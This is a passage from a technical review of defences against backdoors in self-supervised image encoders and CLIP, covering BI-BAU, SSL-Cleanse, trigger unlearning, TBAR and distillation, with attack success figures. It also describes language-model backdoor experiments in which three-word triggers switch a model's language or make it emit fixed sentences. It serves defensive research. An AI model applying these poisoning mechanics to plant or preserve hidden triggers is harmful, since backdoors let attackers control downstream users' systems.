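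Poisoning attacks can produce smaller movements. In the mixture model by Li and colleagues, if the trigger's own features are $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the mixture is half and half, the ship moves to $(0.2, 0.4)$. The distance falls from 1.6 to about 0.55, which is smaller than the harmless shift.

A contrastive loss helps in some cases because it is higher when a perturbation makes one image resemble another. Suppose the batch contains only the ship and a truck with features $(0.8, 0.6)$, and $\tau = 0.5$. The trigger that moves the ship onto the truck then has a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{0.4}) \approx 0.91$. The harmless shift to $(0, 1)$ has a higher loss, $\ln(1 + e^{1.2}) \approx 1.46$, because it also leaves the ship closer to the truck than to its original features. But real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, and most directions don't lead towards any particular image. A harmless shift at right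 angles to both the ship and the truck has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the search would choose the trigger over it. The loss still doesn't single out the attacker's target, and a perturbation that moves the ship onto a more distant image, such as a dog, could have a higher loss than either.

A search that misses the trigger in the first round may find it later. Once the weight update has reduced the harmless shift found first, the next search has to find another large shift, and the backdoor ranks higher among those that remain. If training continued until the worst perturbation moved the features by less than 0.1 on average, no trigger within the size limit could move them by 0.2 on average, provided the search found the worst case. But suppressing each harmless shift also changes the encoder, and some of those changes may remove sensitivity to details that a later classifier needs.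 SAU's search for shared adversarial examples avoids much of this problem, but it needs class predictions.

### Steering the search towards the backdoor

BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) is designed to reduce this waste by guiding the search. Its main form needs labelled clean images, but its explanation of which perturbations are worth training on also applies to encoders.

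Zhu and colleagues borrow the account from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence. Such networks often forget an earlier task when they learn a later one. This is called catastrophic forgetting and is usually a problem, but here the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues describe a repaired model as having gone through three tasks: clean training (giving weights $\theta_c$), backdoor training ($\theta_b$) and unlearning ($\theta_u$). Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean one on both clean and triggered images.

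They then assume that the network's output changes linearly with its weights. Under this assumption, complete unlearning means that for every clean or triggered image $x$,

$$\nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot \big[(\theta_u - \theta_b) + (\theta_b - \theta_c)\big] = 0$$

where $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which the linear model treats as constant. For triggered images, the equation holds if unlearning exactly reverses the change that the backdoor made, $\theta_u - \theta_b = -(\theta_b - \theta_c)$. For clean images, Zhu and colleagues assume that the backdoor changed nothing, so unlearning must change nothing either. They conclude that the unlearning task should align with the backdoor task, in the opposite direction, and be orthogonal (at right angles) to the clean task.

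For example, suppose a network has two weights, clean training leads to $(3, 0)$, and the backdoor then moves them to $(3, 2)$. The ideal unlearning step is $(0, -2)$, which reverses the backdoor's change and leaves the first weight alone. Zhu and colleagues prove only that exact reversal is sufficient, although they present alignment as a necessary condition. The product above is also zero whenever the total weight change is at right angles to the gradients for the relevant images, and a network with millions of weights has many such changes.

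The defender doesn't know $\theta_c$, so they have to turn the condition into a rule about images. Zhu and colleagues argue that a useful adversarial example $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ should behave like a real triggered image, which the backdoored model assigns to the target class and a clean model still labels correctly. This would exclude many of the perturbations that waste training, because a change that also confuses a clean model is not specific to the backdoor.

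The clean model is missing, however. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the task as blind inversion, which means recovering an unknown input from its output when the function that connects them is also unknown. Here the input is the adversarial example, the output is its correct label $y$, and the function is the clean model. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between estimating two unknowns:

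1. In the expectation step, the current repaired copy $f_\theta$ stands in for the clean model, and the algorithm estimates which adversarial examples are plausible. By Bayes' rule, their probability is proportional to $p(y \mid \tilde{x}, \theta)\, p(\tilde{x} \mid \theta)$. The first factor favours examples that the copy still labels correctly, and the second favours examples that resemble the backdoor.
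2. In the maximisation step, the algorithm holds those examples fixed and updates $\theta$ to make the correct labels more probable. This gives a better stand-in for the clean model, and the procedure repeats.

These steps correspond to the inner search and the outer update of adversarial training. When the target class is unknown, the inner search maximises

$$\ell_{ce}\big(f_b(\tilde{x}), y\big) - \lambda_1 \ell_{kd} + \lambda_2 \ell_{prior}$$

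where $f_b$ is the suspect model and $\ell_{ce}$ is cross-entropy. The first term pushes the suspect model towards a wrong answer. The second, a distillation loss, keeps the copy's answer on $\tilde{x}$ close both to the correct label and to the suspect model's answer on the clean image. The label gets 80% of the weight in this term.

The third term rewards a feature shift $z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)$ that aligns with the difference between the two models' final-layer weights, an estimate of the backdoor's direction. It also contains $-\cos(\beta + k\pi/2)$, where $\beta$ is the angle between the feature shift and the clean features, and $k$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This cosine component is largest at $\beta = 90°$ when $k = 1$, which protects the clean features most, and at $\beta = 180°$ when $k = 0$.

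The outer update trains the copy to label clean and adversarial images correctly. It also penalizes changes to weights that matter on the clean images, and adds a second penalty that shrinks as weights that matter on the adversarial images change.

With labels for 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the untargeted version reduced the average ASR over eight attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier from 99.64% to 1.41%, while ACC fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. In the same test, SAU left an average ASR of 9.96% and an ACC of 83.82%. In a separate comparison over four attacks, the average ASR was 5.32% after ordinary adversarial training and 1.60% after full BI-BAU. Adding only the terms that protect clean accuracy raised the ASR to 10.15%, and adding only those that target the backdoor lowered ACC from 85.12% to 80.82%, so both sets of terms seem necessary.

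The search worked even though its limits could exclude the actual trigger. Zhu and colleagues limited each pixel change to 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a conspicuous patch can change pixels by much more. BI-BAU still reduced the ASR of BadNets, a patch attack, from 99.70% to 1.10%. This supports the idea behind CBD that an adversarial example can substitute for a trigger even when their pixels are not similar.

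Zhu and colleagues chose some settings according to the attack. A defender who doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor can't do this, and may not get the same results. Zhu and colleagues set $k = 0.8$ for ordinary attacks, 0.4 for an attack that imitates reflections, and 0.2 for four attacks that mix clean and backdoor features. By the formula above, lowering $k$ from 0.8 to 0.2 moves the preferred angle from 108° to 162°. They also changed the learning rate and one of the penalty weights.

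### When the clean and backdoor tasks overlap

The theory depends on the clean and backdoor tasks being nearly independent. As evidence, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack in two phases. Learning the backdoor first and the clean task second gave about the same final ACC and ASR as the reverse order. But the model was a classifier trained with labels, and BadNets uses a simple patch that has little to do with the images under it.

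Self-supervised encoders may be different. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) finds that in contrastive attacks, unlike supervised ones, the clean and backdoor tasks are "deeply intertwined", both in the features and throughout training. It concludes that defences designed for supervised attacks are often inadequate for contrastive ones and hard to adapt. The calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that this is because CTRL uses a single loss to teach the encoder both tasks, so there may be no separate backdoor direction for unlearning to follow.

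Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of overlap by designing an attack against their own method. They trained backdoored classifiers to bring triggered images close to real images of the target class in feature space. BI-BAU still reduced the ASR of the attack's two versions to 2.30% and 9.60%, but ACC fell by 17.6 points on average, to about 75%. They acknowledge that stronger overlap could defeat the defence. If contrastive attacks produce this kind of overlap by default, a defender with an encoder should expect to lose more accuracy than the four points lost in the CIFAR-10 results.

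### Captions in place of labels

Zhu and colleagues extend BI-BAU to CLIP by replacing class labels with captions. The cross-entropy terms become CLIP's contrastive loss between a perturbed image and its caption. For the distillation term, they compute the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption, and penalise perturbations that change this pattern. For instance, an image of a ship should stay closer to captions about boats than to captions about dogs. CLIP has no final classification layer, so the term that used that layer's weights becomes the squared distance between the features of the perturbed and original images. The angle part stays the same. The outer update changes the image encoder but not the text encoder.

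The published formula appears to have a sign error. The inner search maximises *minus* the CLIP loss, which would pull the perturbed image towards its own caption. The rest of the method requires pushing the image away, which a plus sign would do. The untargeted version for classifiers has a plus sign in the same place. The sign is worth checking before implementing the extension from the formula alone.

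Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's released CLIP model using BadNets and BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. They gave the defender 50,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection. They measured ACC and ASR by having the model classify ImageNet photographs from class names, without further training. BadCLIP still had an ASR of 92.12% after CleanCLIP, an existing defence for CLIP, was applied. Zhu and colleagues describe BI-BAU's ASR as consistently low for both attacks and its loss of accuracy as marginal, but they show its scores only in a chart without exact values. The test also covers only one model and two attacks.

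*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) provides some independent support for using adversarial examples in this setting. It proposes ABD, a form of data augmentation that aligns features with adversarial examples. Compared with CleanCLIP, ABD reduced the ASR by 8.66% for BadNet, 10.52% for Blended and 53.64% for BadCLIP, with an average loss of 1.73% in clean accuracy. Despite the large reduction for BadCLIP, the backdoor may remain. If CleanCLIP left an ASR of 92%, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and the reduction is in percentage points, ABD would still leave about 38%.

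The CLIP version of BI-BAU uses no class labels, but it still relies on captions for supervision. A caption such as "a truck parked outside a shop" names what is in the picture, so it provides much of the same information as a label. Someone has to confirm that the captions match the images. The defence also assumes that nobody has tampered with the text encoder, which it uses to assess the images but keeps fixed and so would not repair.

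A team with several thousand photographs and no captions would have to obtain captions first. If its encoder is a SimCLR model, captions would not help, because the model has no text encoder to compare them with. The team could replace CLIP's contrastive loss with SimCLR's and keep the angle term, which needs only features. But this would be a new method, and the results for CLIP would not show that it works.

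## Finding the trigger and unlearning it

A defender without captions or labels can treat clusters of images with similar features as classes. For each cluster, the defender can search for the smallest pattern that makes other images look like they belong to it, as Neural Cleanse does for each class. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. If the pattern for a cluster is suspiciously small, that cluster is probably the attacker's target, and the defender can use the pattern in place of the trigger when training the encoder to ignore it.

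SSL-Cleanse, the defence by Zheng and colleagues, works this way. Its clusters don't have to match human categories exactly. If a cluster mixes trucks with a few buses, a truck trigger still moves other images into it. Clusters that are much too broad are a bigger problem. With 20 clusters for 100 classes, each cluster holds five classes on average, so most steps in a search for a "truck" trigger would optimise it to imitate other classes.

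### Estimating the number of clusters

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides feature vectors into $K$ groups so that each vector is in the group whose mean is nearest. The defender has to supply $K$. To compare values of $K$, SSL-Cleanse uses the silhouette score, which for image $i$ is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the mean distance from the image to the other images in its cluster, and $b(i)$ is the mean distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. If $a(i) = 0.2$ and $b(i) = 0.8$, the score is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, so the image fits its cluster well. A negative score means the image is closer to another cluster than to its own.

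Kneedle, the standard method, averages these scores over all images for each candidate $K$ and plots the averages against $K$. It rescales the curve to run from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and picks the $K$ at the curve's knee, the point furthest from the straight line between those two ends. One noisy score can create a false knee, which may explain why Kneedle finds only 20 clusters in ImageNet-100. Zheng and colleagues' version, Sliding Window Kneedle, first replaces each score with the average of itself and its neighbours, for example over a window of three.

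On ImageNet-100, the smoothed curve gave exactly 100 clusters. Detection accuracy, the share of encoders that SSL-Cleanse correctly classifies as clean or backdoored, rose by 30% from its level with 20 clusters, reaching 80%. If the 30% means percentage points, accuracy with 20 clusters was 50%, no better than random guessing.

This test favoured the method because the images came from the 100 classes that the encoder was trained on, and the algorithm can only return a value from a list the defender chose in advance. A team's several thousand assorted photographs may have no natural number of clusters.

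### Two candidate triggers for each cluster

For each cluster $i$, SSL-Cleanse looks for one trigger that covers few pixels and another that changes pixel values only a little. At each step it draws an image $x_i$ from the cluster and an image $x_j$ from any other cluster, and makes two altered copies of $x_j$:

$$x_j^1 = (1-m_i^1)\cdot x_j + m_i^1\cdot\Delta_i^1, \qquad x_j^2 = (1-m_i^2)\cdot x_j + m_i^2\cdot\Delta_i^2$$

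The pattern $\Delta$ contains pixel values. The mask $m$ controls how much of the pattern replaces the original image at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The search adjusts the masks and patterns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{size}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i), f(x_j^1)\big) + \lambda\,|m_i^1|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i), f(x_j^2)\big) + \lambda\,|m_i^2\cdot\Delta_i^2|$$

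The first term in each loss makes the altered image's features resemble those of cluster $i$. The second keeps the trigger small, either in the area it covers or in the total size of its pixel values. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01 and changes during the search.

The two losses correspond to the two poisoning attacks that SSL-Cleanse is designed for. SSL-Backdoor's patch should give a small mask, and CTRL's faint pattern should give a large mask with small pixel values. The defender doesn't need to know which attack took place because SSL-Cleanse runs both searches.

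The second penalty is zero where the mask is 1 and the pattern is 0, so the search can erase parts of the original image without being penalized. A completely blank image is unlikely to resemble any particular cluster, but partial erasure could make some clusters seem easier to reach than they are.

### Testing for an outlier

In a clean encoder, making a ship look like a truck should take about as large a pattern as making it look like a dog. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger offers a shortcut to one cluster. SSL-Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the recovered triggers using the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse:

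$$M(x_i, x) = \frac{|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{median}\big(|x - \mathrm{median}(x)|\big)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the list of trigger sizes and $x_i$ is the size for cluster $i$. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Suppose there are five clusters with mask sizes of 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 0, 10, 5, 5 and 80. The median of those distances is 5, so the denominator is $1.4826 \times 5 \approx 7.41$. The last cluster has an index of $80/7.41 \approx 10.8$, well above the threshold of 2. The next highest index, for the mask of size 110, is about 1.3.

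SSL-Cleanse applies the same test to the trigger norms. If any norm is a low outlier, it reports a backdoor and passes the corresponding triggers to the unlearning step.

A threshold of 2 is low for a test that runs once per cluster. If the cluster sizes in a clean encoder were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance of at least one false outlier would then be about 21% with ten clusters and about 90% with 100. The real false alarm rate on ImageNet-100 is much lower, at around 15%, so the actual sizes must have fewer extreme values at the low end. This may not hold for a defender with different images.

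### Unlearning the recovered trigger

For unlearning, SSL-Cleanse makes a copy $f'$ of the suspect encoder $f$ and freezes the original. It then goes through the images cluster by cluster:

1. Make two altered views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of a clean image.
2. Pick one of the recovered triggers at random, leaving out the trigger that leads to the image's own cluster.
3. With probability 50%, add this trigger to the image before making the second view. Call the resulting view $\hat{x}_2$, whether or not it has a trigger.
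4. Update $f'$ to minimise $-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_1), f'(\hat{x}_2)\big)$.

The frozen encoder receives only the clean view, so its features are a safe target as long as the images are clean. A cat photograph with a trigger should get the features that the original encoder gives to a cat. The views without a trigger keep $f'$ close to the original on ordinary images. Zheng and colleagues report that a 50% rate best balanced removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy.

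SSL-Cleanse is close to feature-space adversarial training with stored targets, except that it looks for patterns that lead to a specific cluster and searches only once, at the start. If that search misses the trigger, no later round can find it.

### How well SSL-Cleanse works

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored. They trained the encoders with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo V2. Each row of the table below covers 150 backdoored and 150 clean encoders, with the three training methods combined. ASR and ACC are averages in percent.

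| Dataset | Attack | Backdoors found | False alarms | ASR before / after | ACC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 99 | 14 | 42.8 / 0.9 | 83.1 / 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 112 | 14 | 73.3 / 1.6 | 81.8 / 80.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 108 | 22 | 33.4 / 0.3 | 60.8 / 59.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 131 | 24 | 41.9 / 0.3 | 52.3 / 50.9 |

The detector classified 81.33% of the encoders correctly. After unlearning, the attack success rate averaged about 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet-100, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

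These residual ASRs are about as low as they could be. If a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 2% of images from other classes in the attacker's target class even without a backdoor. The same calculation for ImageNet-100 gives about 0.5%. So when SSL-Cleanse has a reconstructed trigger, training on that reconstruction alone seems to disable the attacker's actual trigger almost completely.

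However, the ASR was low even before the defence in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset, attack and training method, at between 32% and 48%. Only CTRL on CIFAR-10 was stronger, at 60% to 82%. Zheng and colleagues didn't test BadEncoder, which has an ASR of over 99%, because they designed SSL-Cleanse for attacks that only poison the data.

The detector also missed 150 of the 600 backdoored encoders. If it finds no outlier, it classifies the encoder as clean and the unlearning step has no trigger to work with, so the backdoor stays. The ASRs after unlearning can't include these cases. For CTRL on CIFAR-10, the detector missed 38 of 150 encoders. If those kept the average ASR of 73.3% and the other 112 fell to 1.6%, the average over all 150 would be about 20%. The true average could be lower, since weak backdoors are probably harder to detect.

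False alarms, which affected 74 of the 600 clean encoders, matter less because they would only lead the defender to train the encoder to ignore a harmless pattern. This would lower accuracy by around one point if the effect is about the same as for backdoored encoders. A defender who cares only about getting a safe encoder could therefore skip the outlier test and always unlearn the smallest few triggers. This would remove some backdoors that fall just short of the threshold, although nobody seems to have tried it.

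The amount of data matters more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. For CTRL with BYOL, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71% when the defender had 5% of the training images (2,500) and 80% with 10%. On ImageNet-100, where 5% is already more than 6,000 images, it rose only from 82% to 85%. With 10% of ImageNet-100, detection took about 20 minutes and unlearning about seven, on two consumer graphics cards. The detector needs two searches for each cluster, so detection on a collection with 1,000 clusters would take roughly ten times as long.

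Because SSL-Cleanse repairs the encoder, the repair carries over to different downstream classifiers. Zheng and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 encoder with an SSL-Backdoor trigger and trained classifiers on it for STL-10 and traffic signs. Unlearning cut the ASR from 36.55% to 1.84% on STL-10 and from 38.28% to 1.03% on traffic signs. ACC on STL-10 fell by 2.5 points, about twice the loss on CIFAR-10.

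A low attack success rate for the original trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that after defences had neutralised the known trigger, other patterns could still activate backdoors in classifiers trained on labelled data more than 90% of the time. Attackers can also design triggers to resist defences. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that its attack on encoders strongly resists existing defences.

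### Planting a trigger in order to remove it

A defender can avoid searching for the attacker's trigger by planting a new one and then unlearning it. Unlearning one trigger also weakens others, including the attacker's.

The paper introducing this defence first showed the effect on a SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10, in which BadEncoder had been used to plant ten patch triggers, each leading to a different class. Training the encoder to unlearn any one of these triggers also greatly reduced the ASR of the others. Unlearning a trigger reconstructed by SSL-Cleanse had a similar but less consistent effect.

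The defence has two stages. In the first, the defender plants a random patch much as a BadEncoder attacker would, using a few reference images of a chosen target class, which the defender can pick by eye. In the second, training moves the features of each patched image back towards those of its clean version and away from the target. Both stages preserve the features of clean images.

The planting stage is necessary because it gives the later unlearning stage something to undo. If an encoder already gives an image nearly the same features with and without a patch, the unlearning loss is close to its minimum and training barely changes the weights.

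The developers report that the defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of four attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadEncoder and CTRL, from 68.87% to 9.05%, while accuracy fell by 1.74 points. They counted all the test images, including those of the target class, so a clean encoder would also have an ASR of about 9%. On ImageNet-100, the average ASR fell from 46.10% to below 2%. The defence used 10% of the training data in these tests, but 1% was enough against BadEncoder.

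The developers also tested SSL-Cleanse and found it much less effective at removing backdoors than their own method, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Zheng and colleagues. Each team was testing its own defence, and they used different attacks and training settings, so neither set of figures is conclusive.

No established theory explains why unlearning carries over from one trigger to another. The developers suggest that unlearning makes a network less sensitive to triggers in general. Evidence from language models suggests that the effect is real but more selective than that. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, became positive or negative in tone, changed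 to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

Training on texts that contained a backdoor's trigger but continued normally removed one backdoor at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average attack success rate (ASR) stayed at nearly 100% when the training targeted other types. A control run on texts without any triggers had no effect, so the backdoors weren't just fading with further training.

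To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals changed the model in similar places and amounts. This suggests that a planted trigger works best if removing it changes the same parts of the network as removing the attacker's trigger would. The triggers in the ten-patch experiment were probably very similar in this respect, because they were all small squares that BadEncoder had planted in the same encoder. The reported success against CTRL's faint frequency pattern is better evidence that the method can work on an unfamiliar trigger.

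A defender could also cover more possibilities by unlearning many different triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) draws triggers at random from a chosen distribution and trains a classifier to give the same features and predictions with and without them. The method maintains accuracy with a cross-entropy loss on labelled images, so it needs labels. For an encoder, the frozen features that SSL-Cleanse uses could replace that loss. The triggers would still need to resemble the attacker's, or at least affect the encoder enough for training to change it.

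### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove backdoors from CLIP with TBAR, a subtraction method that builds on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the model gives it the ability to do the task, and subtracting it can remove that ability.

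The defender starts with a small "forget set" of images that contain the trigger, paired with the attacker's target. Training the suspect model on these pairs strengthens the backdoor and moves the weights from $\theta_b$ to $\theta_{b+t}$. The defender then takes the difference and moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

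The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the trigger vector to subtract. For example, suppose a backdoor has moved a network's two weights from $(3,0)$ to $(3,2)$, and training on the forget set moves them to $(3.1, 2.5)$. The trigger vector is then $(0.1, 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 4$, subtracting $(0.4, 2)$ from the backdoored weights gives $(2.6, 0)$, which removes the backdoor's change to the second weight but also shifts the first weight by 0.4. The method therefore works well only if the trigger vector has little effect on clean images.

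Abdelraheem and colleagues call this condition weight disentanglement. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ be the weights before the attack, and let $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$ be the task vectors for the clean task and the backdoor. The condition is that

$$f(x;\, \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean} \\ f(x;\, \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger} \end{cases}$$

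Removing the backdoor's vector doesn't change how the model behaves on clean images. In experiments, the two sides of this equation agreed closely over a wide range of scalings. For clean images, this agreement partly restates the method's success, because the clean vector is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the trigger vector.

The result seems to contradict the finding in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that contrastive attacks intertwine the clean and backdoor tasks, but the attacks are different. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a trained model on triggered images with the wrong label or caption, an association the model has to learn separately from its ordinary knowledge. CTRL puts its trigger only on real images of the target class while the encoder is first learning to recognise them. TBAR's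 success on CLIP is therefore weak evidence that subtraction would work on an encoder poisoned with CTRL.

When the defender knows the trigger and the target, TBAR works almost perfectly. In the hardest case, BadCLIP on the large CLIP model ViT-L/14, TBAR used 1,500 triggered pairs to reduce the ASR from 99.97% to 0.14%, while CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs and left an ASR of 73.63%. A trigger vector can also transfer to another model. Vectors from a backdoored ImageNet classifier removed the backdoor from a SUN397 (scene recognition) classifier with the same trigger but a different target class, though in one case ACC fell by 12 points.

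Our team doesn't know the trigger, so it would need the version for unknown attacks, which has four steps:

1. Run DECREE, the detector by Feng and colleagues, which searches for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same features.
2. Add this pattern to images and have CLIP choose among the class names in ImageNet. The class it predicts is the guess for the attacker's target.
3. Write captions for that class, pair them with images that contain the pattern, and compute the trigger vector from these pairs.
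4. Increase $\alpha$ until the recovered pattern stops working, and then typically for ten more steps, unless ACC falls below a set limit.

The extra steps help because the real trigger's ASR keeps falling after the recovered pattern stops working. The table below compares the two versions. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in percent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Attack known | Attack unknown |
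|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG (sine-wave overlay) | 61.36 / 99.01 | 59.02 / 0.42 | 55.41 / 5.43 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
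| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 74.42 / 0.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 72.67 / 0.14 | not possible |

Without knowledge of the attack, TBAR still removed most of these backdoors, but the results were less consistent. For Blended and SIG on the smaller model, ACC fell almost to the lower limit of 90% of its original value. The simple BadNet patch still had an ASR of 15.28% on the larger model. BadCLIP has no result because DECREE doesn't detect it, which leaves TBAR without a trigger to subtract.

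Subtracting a fixed vector has advantages over gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to do worse on the triggered pairs. With the recovered Blended pattern on the smaller model, gradient ascent left an ASR of 76.40%, compared with 0.90% for TBAR. Even with the real trigger, it often damaged ACC if training continued too long.

The version for unknown attacks still needs labels. Abdelraheem and colleagues chose $\alpha$ with 5,000 labelled ImageNet images, and needed the class names and CLIP's text encoder to guess the target. The target of all the image-caption attacks was "banana", an ImageNet class. For SIG, they also needed a clean copy of CLIP, because the recovered pattern made both the backdoored model and the clean one answer "television". They identified the real target only by comparing the two models' scores, which showed that "banana" had shifted most. A team with a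 clean copy of its encoder would have no reason to repair the suspect one.

TBAR can work on networks other than CLIP. When the attack was known, it removed backdoors from an image model pre-trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no captions, and ACC fell by about five points. But those backdoors were planted with labelled CIFAR-100 images, and a SimCLR encoder on its own comes with no labels or captions to put in the forget set. The defender could instead take the cluster that SSL-Cleanse flags, and use its average features as the target and the trigger recovered for it as the pattern. No one has published a test of this combination, and it would still fail on the quarter of backdoored encoders in which SSL-Cleanse finds no trigger.

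## Distilling a clean encoder from the suspect one

A defence can rely on a frozen copy of the suspect encoder, like the one SSL-Cleanse uses for its training targets, without searching for a trigger. The suspect encoder is the teacher, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images. If the backdoor activates only when a trigger is present, the student should learn the useful features but not the backdoor. Some distillation defences, including the one in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), assume a clean teacher, which the defender here doesn't have.

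### What a student can learn from clean images

With a teacher $f$, a student $f'$ and the cosine distance $d$, plain imitation minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f'(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

No triggered image appears in this loss, so a student with random initial weights has no obvious way to learn what the trigger does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, where they distilled backdoored ImageNet classifiers into smaller ones using clean images. For four standard attacks on a ResNet-50 teacher, the ASR was at least 97.7% in the teacher and at most 0.8% in the student. However, their training loss also had an ordinary classification term, and they had far more images than our team.

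If the student instead starts as a copy of the teacher, its features already match the teacher's, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing. A defender can make the loss nonzero by altering the teacher first, but clean images still produce little gradient for weights that respond only to the trigger.

A student that starts from random weights can also inherit a backdoor if the backdoor relies on features that clean images use too. Lee and colleagues tested a backdoor based on patterns already common in clean images, and its attack success rate stayed above 94% in the students. The parts of the teacher that drove this backdoor were also active on ordinary images, so the students learned them too.

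Distillation seems to weaken some encoder backdoors much more than others. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced the attack success rate of CTRL from 44.05% to 9.68%. The success rate of BLTO, which optimises its trigger for contrastive training, fell only from 52.45% to 40.95%. They think BLTO is harder to remove because its features are entangled with benign ones.

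### Distillation defences made for classifiers

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is a defence for classifiers. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on labelled clean images to make a teacher, then trains the suspect model, as the student, to match the teacher's attention maps. These maps record how strongly each region of an image activates a layer.

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, argue that NAD doesn't transfer well to encoders because the teacher, fine-tuned on a small clean set, loses much of what it had learned but keeps part of the backdoor. The student then learns from this damaged teacher. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SSLDefender*, add that without labels to correct the model, accuracy is bound to fall even when the defence lowers the ASR.

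Distillation does not require labels. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), Pang, Sun and colleagues trained students to match a suspect classifier's class probabilities on 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Each student started with the suspect's weights, but with some replaced by random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the deepest blocks. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.15 points. An encoder does not output class probabilities, but a student can match its features instead.

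Han, Song and colleagues tested the argument directly on encoders. They used a fine-tuned teacher, an attention loss and 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data, and varied the student's initial weights. "Warm-up" in the table means the student started from random weights and first trained on the clean images with a contrastive loss. The middle columns give BadEncoder's ASR, which was above 98% before the defence. Average ACC was 75.92%.

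| Student's initial weights | STL-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Average ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect encoder's | 24.37 | 51.71 | 6.44 | 69.54 |
| Random | 11.88 | 34.95 | 5.63 | 70.22 |
| Warm-up | 12.23 | 28.53 | 5.06 | 68.81 |

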